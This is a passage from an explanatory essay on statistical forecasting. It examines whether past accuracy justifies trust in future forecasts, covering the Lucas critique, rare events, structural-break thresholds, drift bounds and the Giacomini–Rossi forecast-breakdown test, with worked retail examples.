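By this argument, past accuracy alone cannot justify trust in future forecasts, however long the record. Claiming only that the record will probably continue does not avoid the problem, because a statement such as "the error will stay below 2 with 95% probability" already assumes a process that links past months to future ones.

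Overparameterised networks are an example of the second premise. One of the linear networks described earlier matched its teacher on every window of three observations but diverged from it without limit at longer lags.

The argument is hard to fault, but it gives a forecaster no reason to prefer one model to another, because it applies equally to an LSTM, a two-parameter trend line and the belief that a dropped cup will fall.

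In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave a practical argument for relying on the past record. If a process has stable long-run frequencies, someone who keeps following the record will eventually find them, and if it has none, no other method will find them either. So the forecaster loses nothing by following the record. But this argument applies only to the long run, and many rules that eventually reach the same frequencies give different forecasts for next month. It is more useful to state what is being assumed about the future and work out how much error that assumption allows.

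### Choosing when every model is in doubt

A retailer ordering stock has to choose a forecast, and past accuracy is the main evidence about which model is best. Distrusting every model's record equally doesn't change how the models rank, so the retailer should still pick the one with the best record.

But a change in the process can hurt one model far more than another. The models that had fitted UK growth best failed worst after its mean shifted. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, describes similar reversals in finance. Until about 1990, a model based on the difference between UK and US interest rates tracked the pound–dollar exchange rate somewhat better than a forecast of no change, but it seems to have lost this advantage later. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch found that most models of US stock returns that had done well in the past, especially around the oil shocks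 of the early 1970s, later forecast worse than the historical average.

A defender of past accuracy can answer that distrusting some models more than others also requires evidence. Some of that evidence comes from knowledge of the mechanism, such as the physics used to show that the streamflow network responded wrongly to warming. Much of the rest comes from how well similar models performed after earlier changes, so it also relies on past accuracy.

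This seems right, but it supports only a ranking. The retailer also has to decide how much spare stock to hold, which depends on the size of the forecast error. Distrust of past accuracy can therefore be a good reason to hold more stock, even if it doesn't change the ranking.

### When people respond to policies and forecasts

The economist Robert Lucas gave a more specific reason for doubt in 1976. Many relations in economic data result from people's decisions, which depend partly on the policies they expect. A new policy leads to new decisions, so a relation that held under the old policy is a poor guide to the effects of the new one. Rossi quotes Lucas's statement that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

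Suppose a shop sells 100 units in a normal month, and its occasional surprise discounts have raised monthly sales to 130. The manager now announces in advance that there will be a discount every March. Some customers who would have bought in February wait, so sales are 85 in February and 145 in March. A model trained on the surprise discounts forecasts 100 for February and 130 for March, and is wrong in both months. Its past accuracy depended on customers not knowing when the next discount would come.

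The Lucas critique applies only where people's decisions shape the outcome. It does not apply to rainfall, for example, which does not depend on what people expect the government to do. The critique also provides no estimate of how much a policy change will alter behaviour, and a minor change may hardly alter it.

Economists usually respond by modelling the decisions themselves, using parameters for preferences and technology that they hope will stay the same under any policy. Whether the parameters do so is an empirical question. Rossi suggests checking such models by how well they forecast, so past accuracy matters even for models designed to remain valid when policy changes.

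A forecast can also change behaviour. Nobody acted on the forecasts in a backtest, but people do in real use, and their actions may alter the outcome. The backtest then measures accuracy on a process that changes once the model is in use.

Financial markets are the standard example of past accuracy that doesn't last. Rossi cites Allan Timmermann's argument that other investors quickly adopt a successful forecasting method, and that their trades remove the pattern it relied on. A 1999 study by Sullivan, Timmermann and White supports this, finding that some trading rules stopped working shortly after publication. Selection could produce the same result, since a rule that had worked only by luck would also stop working.

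Central banks can make a useful predictor look useless. Suppose demand pressure of $g$ would raise inflation by $g$ percentage points, and the bank raises interest rates by enough to cancel a share $\theta$ of it. Then

$$\text{inflation} = \text{target} + (1-\theta)\,g + \text{noise}.$$

If the bank cancels all of the pressure, $\theta$ is 1 and $g$ does not help to predict inflation, although it would drive inflation if the bank did nothing. A network trained on data from such a period would learn to ignore demand. If the bank later cancelled only half of the pressure, the network would miss every rise in inflation that demand caused.

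Acting on a forecast can also make a bad forecast look perfect. Suppose customers want 100 units, but the model forecasts 80, so the shop stocks 80 and sells 80. The recorded error is zero and will stay at zero for as long as the shop follows the forecast. The shop still has a record of the model's accuracy, but that record compares forecasts with sales, and the shop needs to know demand.

A record of forecasts that people used avoids part of this problem, because the outcomes already include people's responses to the forecasts. But it is good evidence only for use on a similar scale. An investment fund that has traded one million dollars on its forecasts has learned little about how prices would react if it traded a billion.

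### Events missing from the record

A ten-year record may contain no disasters simply because it is short. Suppose a disaster happens once in 50 years on average, with the same 1 in 600 chance every month. The probability that a 120-month record will contain none is then $(1-1/600)^{120}$, or 82%. If the squared error is 100 times larger in a month with a disaster, the true expected squared error is 16.5% higher than in a record without one.

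In practice, the forecaster does not know how rare the event is. If it has not occurred in 120 months, the upper 95% confidence limit for its chance of occurring in a given month is about 2.5%, or 26% in a given year. At that limit, the expected error would be about 3.4 times the recorded error.

This can happen even if the process does not change. If the event was always possible, the error it causes contributes to the expected error under the old process, so the shortfall is part of the generalisation gap in the error identity.

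Forecasts of US economic growth before the Great Recession are a well-known example. Rossi compares forecasts made three quarters ahead by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters. Both were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, when there was no recession, but then badly underestimated the fall in output. Rossi also cites a finding that the indicators that would have helped during the crisis were not the ones that helped in normal times. Choosing indicators by their record in normal times would therefore have meant choosing the wrong ones.

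A forecaster can reduce this risk by pooling many series to train one network. An event that is rare in one place may be common across many, and training on 531 river basins exposed a network to floods that a single river's record might lack. Pooling does not help with events that have never happened anywhere, and it helps less with events that affect every series at once, because thousands of series then provide only one example.

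### Breaks too small to matter

James Stock and Mark Watson reported in 1996 that structural breaks were widespread in US economic series, but that modelling the breaks did little to improve forecasts. This suggests another argument for trusting past accuracy, which is that most breaks are small and correcting for a small break can lose more accuracy than it gains. Evidence that a process has changed is therefore not enough reason to discard a model or its record.

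Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, work out how small a break has to be for a forecast that ignores it to be more accurate. They compare a forecast that uses all the data with one that uses only the data after the break, which is less biased but noisier.

In the simplest case, the forecast is the average of past sales. Let $T$ be the number of months, $\tau$ the share of them before the break, $\Delta$ the change in the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the monthly noise. The excess squared errors are

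$$\tau^2\Delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{T} \ \text{ (all data)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{T(1-\tau)} \ \text{ (after the break)}.$$

They are equal when $\Delta = \sigma/\sqrt{T\tau(1-\tau)}$, which is one standard error of the estimated change. For a shop with noise of 5 units and a break halfway through 120 months, this is 0.9 units. If the mean changed by less than that, the shop should ignore the break even if it knows the exact date.

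The threshold is higher when the date of the break is unknown, because the forecaster may cut the data in the wrong place. According to *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?*, a plain-language summary of the research, the threshold is about three of these units for an early break and stays above one for a late break. For the shop, with a break after 24 of the 120 months, three units are about 3.4 sales a month.

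How much a break affects a forecast also depends on the current inputs. If the effect of temperature on sales has doubled but next month's temperature will be average, using the old coefficient adds little error. Boot and Pick therefore test whether a break matters for the forecast being made, rather than whether any coefficient has changed. Even when the date of the break is known, their test statistic has to exceed 7.00 at the 5% level, compared with 3.84 in a standard test of whether a single coefficient has changed.

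In ten-year windows of 130 US economic and financial series, a standard test detected two to three times as many breaks as a test for breaks that matter for forecasting. Acting only on the breaks that mattered gave clearly lower average errors than acting on every break the standard test detected.

This is good evidence against reacting to every detected change. It is weaker evidence that a past record will hold, because rare large breaks can dominate the average increase in error. If nine breaks out of ten add 2% to the squared error and the tenth adds 400%, as the new competitor did for the shop's original model, the average break adds about 42%. The study also compares ways of fitting a model to data that already include the break, so it does not measure how much accuracy a model loses in the first months after an unexpected break.

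### One long regime or several short ones

A regime is a period in which the process being forecast stays roughly the same. A long record within one regime measures accuracy under one set of conditions. A record that covers several regimes also shows how the model's accuracy responded when conditions changed, so it is stronger evidence if conditions may change again, even if it contains no more months.

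In *The Future of Forecasting*, Gardner and Makridakis (1988) complained that most studies made all their forecasts from a single date. They recommended forecasting from successive dates (origins) to judge whether accuracy is stable. However, even 120 origins cover only one regime if they all fall within one calm decade.

Averaging over several regimes can also hide bias in forecasts. Rossi shows that the Federal Reserve and professional forecasters underestimated US inflation in the 1970s and overestimated it for two decades after 1980. These biases partly cancel over the whole period, so the forecasts look better on average than they were in either part. Rossi therefore recommends measuring accuracy over shorter periods.

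Three regimes are a very small sample, and a fourth may resemble none of them. This limits how much a varied record can prove, although a single-regime record is an even smaller sample. Forecasters can also draw the boundaries between regimes after seeing the errors, which is another form of selection. They can deal with this by setting the boundaries from outside events, such as recessions or changes of policy, before they look at the errors.

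### Slow change instead of no change

A forecaster who often retrains a model on new data does not need the process being forecast to stay constant. If the process changes slowly, recent months are a good guide to the next one, so the forecaster can expect next month's error to be close to the recent error.

Kuznetsov and Mohri make this argument precise. Suppose there are $N$ candidate models and each has a loss between 0 and $M$. The forecaster gives each past month $t$ a weight $q_t$, with the weights summing to 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it holds for every candidate at once that

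$$\text{expected error next month} \le \sum_t q_t\,e_t + \text{disc}(q) + M\,\lVert q\rVert\sqrt{2\log\frac{N}{\delta}},$$

where $e_t$ is the model's error in month $t$. The first term is its weighted past error, and $\text{disc}(q)$ is the discrepancy described earlier, which measures how far the process has moved. The last term is the price of choosing among many models with limited data. In it, $\lVert q\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which equals $1/\sqrt{s}$ for equal weights on the latest $s$ months. For infinite families of models, a measure of the family's richness replaces $N$.

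The forecaster can calculate the first and last terms. Kuznetsov and Mohri split the discrepancy into two parts:

- *From the weighted past to the last $s$ months.* The forecaster can estimate this part by comparing each candidate's recent average error with its weighted average error and taking the largest difference. If one candidate's average error is 0.30 over the last year and 0.20 over the whole record, the estimate is at least 0.10.
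- *From the last $s$ months to next month.* No data can reveal this part. It is the remainder of up to $(s+1)/2 \times M\gamma$ from before, where $\gamma$ is the assumed limit on monthly change.

Even the first part is hard to estimate from a short series. With 100 candidates, 120 equally weighted months, a recent period of 12 months and 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 1.07 times the largest possible loss.

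The second part depends on how slow "slow" is. Suppose the forecaster uses equal weights on the last $s$ months and ignores everything earlier, so there is no first part to estimate. With 100 candidates, a largest loss of 1 and 95% confidence, these are the windows that give the lowest bound:

| Largest change per month | Best window | Unmeasured change | Complexity term | Total added to recent error |
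|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,150 months | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 0.1% | 248 months | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 53 months | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

With a change of 1% a month, the guarantee is almost useless. A window of 12 months would reduce the unmeasured change to 0.065 but raise the complexity term to 1.13. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the process changes slowly compared with the time the model needs to learn. An overparameterised network trained on one series may need a long time. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors may be much lower.

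Trusting past accuracy also requires some limit on how fast the distribution changes. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a 1996 result by Barve and Long for yes-or-no forecasts under a drifting distribution. In the worst case, the error is at least about $(d\gamma)^{1/3}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of models and $\gamma$ is the rate of drift. Leaving out constants, a drift of 0.1% a month gives an error of 0.14 when $d$ is 3 and 0.49 when $d$ is 120, hardly better than tossing a coin. Richer classes are therefore more exposed to drift in the worst case, although trained models may use little of that richness.

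The discrepancy can also be small when a process changes a lot, provided the changes recur. A retailer forecasting December sales can give all the weight to past Decembers, which may resemble the coming one much more than last month does. However, this leaves a smaller sample. With 120 months of data, equal weights on the ten Decembers give $\lVert q\rVert = 0.32$, compared with 0.09 for equal weights on every month.

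Updating has less support in practice. Gardner and Makridakis reviewed research from the early 1980s and found that models whose parameters adapted over time had done no better than models with fixed parameters, and possibly worse. A likely reason is that models that adapt to recent data also adapt to the noise in it.

The argument fails in any case when there is a sudden break, because the limit $\gamma$ has to cover the largest monthly change and a single jump can make the bound useless. Retraining shortens the period of poor forecasts after a jump but cannot prevent the first bad one. A network whose weights stay fixed for years does not get this benefit.

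### Testing for a forecast breakdown

Forecasters cannot observe next month's change, but they can check whether a model has already begun to fail. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as out-of-sample performance that is significantly worse than in-sample performance. Their test has four steps:

1. Fit the model to $m$ observations and calculate its average in-sample loss.
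2. Forecast a later observation, measure the loss, and subtract the average in-sample loss. The difference is called the surprise loss.
3. Move the forecast origin forward and repeat, until there are $n$ surprise losses. The forecaster can keep the original fit, or refit the model to a rolling or expanding window.
4. Calculate the average surprise loss, $\overline{SL}$, and the statistic

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\overline{SL}}{\hat\sigma}.$$

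A value above 1.645 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level. The estimate $\hat\sigma$ allows for noise in both the in-sample and out-of-sample averages. If the forecaster fits the model only once and the losses are independent, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the losses multiplied by $1+n/m$.

Suppose a model has an average squared error of 1.0 on the 60 months used to fit it and 1.5 on the next 36. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of 1.41, then $\hat\sigma$ is about 1.79 and $t = 6 \times 0.5/1.79 \approx 1.68$, which is just large enough to count as a breakdown under the test.

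Part of the increase may be ordinary overfitting. By the error identity, the average surprise loss estimates the generalisation gap plus the effect of any change in the process. The earlier formula gives a gap of about $2s^2k/m$ for a linear regression with $k$ coefficients and noise variance $s^2$, which is 0.17 with five coefficients. Subtracting this lowers $t$ to 1.12, which is too low to be evidence of a breakdown.

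The correction matters even for very small models. In simulations of a stable process with two coefficients, using rolling windows of 50 observations and 150 forecasts, the uncorrected test indicated a breakdown 49% of the time. The correction reduced this to 7%, close to the intended 5%.

This formula does not work for a network that fits its training data almost exactly. The network's in-sample loss is near zero, so nearly every later error counts as a surprise, even if the process never changes. A sensible adaptation replaces the in-sample loss with the error on an earlier test period that was not used for training or model selection. The test then measures whether the error grew between two out-of-sample periods.

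Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to the Phillips curve, which forecasts changes in inflation from unemployment and past inflation. They tried five versions of the model on two sets of US data. With the figures available to policymakers at the time, all five versions broke down at a horizon of 12 months, with p-values of 0.002 or less. With revised figures, none broke down at 12 months, but all five did at one month. The same model can therefore pass or fail the test depending on the horizon and on whether the data have been revised.

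The researchers also tried to predict breakdowns by regressing the surprise losses on information available at the time of each forecast, including the recent volatility of inflation and estimates of how the Federal Reserve was setting interest rates. A forecaster can put current values into the fitted equation and expect a breakdown if the predicted surprise loss is clearly above zero.

At 12 months, low inflation volatility strongly predicted larger surprise losses. The evidence for the three policy measures was weaker, with joint p-values between 0.04 and 0.10. Predicting breakdowns also relies on a past relation, so it can fail for the same reasons as the original model.

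### Why a passed test does not settle the future

The test covers only forecasts whose outcomes are known. If the shop's model passes in month 120 and the competitor opens in month 121, the pass was correct but gave no warning.

A pass is also weak evidence when there are few forecasts. In the example with 60 months of training data, ignoring the correction for overfitting, the squared error has to rise by about 49% to fail the test with 36 forecasts, and by about 74% with 12. A model whose squared error has risen by a third would usually pass.

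Changes in the data can also offset each other. Rossi considers a model that always forecasts zero for an outcome $y = \beta x + \varepsilon$. Its expected squared error is the variance of the noise $\varepsilon$ plus $\beta^2$ times the variance of $x$. Suppose the noise variance falls from 1.0 to 0.6 while the part due to $x$ rises from 0 to 0.4. The model's error stays at 1.0, so its accuracy looks stable, although a forecast that used $x$ would now have an error of 0.6. If the noise variance later returns to 1.0, the model's error will rise to 1.4. Offsetting changes are plausible, since many US economic series became much less volatile in the mid-1980s.

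A failed test also does not prove that replacing the model would help. If only the noise has increased, the model may still give the best available point forecasts, but its prediction intervals would need to be wider.

Testing the model's coefficients for breaks would not solve these problems. Rossi shows that a change in the coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy. In one set of simulations, Giacomini and Rossi kept the coefficients constant and used actual US unemployment as the input. A standard test for changing coefficients indicated a change every time. With 150 observations for fitting and 150 forecasts, their corrected test indicated a breakdown only 4% to 6% of the time.

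### Two models with the same past error

Suppose a retailer has two models, each with an average squared error of 1.0 over 120 months. The retailer tested model A in one calm period. It tested model B in three 40-month periods, with average squared errors of 1.0 in a calm period, 0.8 in a boom and 1.2 in a recession. All the forecasts came from rolling origins, and the retailer did not choose either model as the best of many attempts.

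If next year is certain to be calm, the evidence slightly favours A. Both models have an error of 1.0 in calm conditions, but A's figure is more reliable because it comes from 120 calm months, compared with 40 for B. If the squared errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1.41, the standard error is 0.13 for A and 0.22 for B.

If the calm may end, B has the better evidence. Its three averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, about what chance would produce, so there is no sign that its accuracy depends on the regime. If we treat the three regimes as a random sample, a 95% prediction interval for the average error in a fourth runs from about 0 to 2.0. The interval is wide, and it is valid only if the next regime is not far stranger than the first three. The retailer cannot calculate such an interval for A, because a single regime gives no information about variation between regimes.

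Suppose the retailer puts the chance that the calm will end next year at 20%. B's expected error is then about 1.0, and A's is $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2X$, where $X$ is A's unknown error outside the calm regime. A is the better choice only if $X$ is below 1.0, and nothing in its record supports that. If A's error in calm months were 0.9, A would be the better choice for any $X$ below 1.4, but the retailer would still need a reason from outside the record, such as a built-in correction for shifts in the mean, to believe that $X$ is that low.

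On these figures, the retailer should choose B but not plan as if B's squared error will stay at 1.0. Spare stock usually rises in proportion to the typical error, which is the square root of the squared error. Preparing for a squared error of 2.0, the top of the interval, would therefore take about 41% more spare stock than preparing for 1.0.
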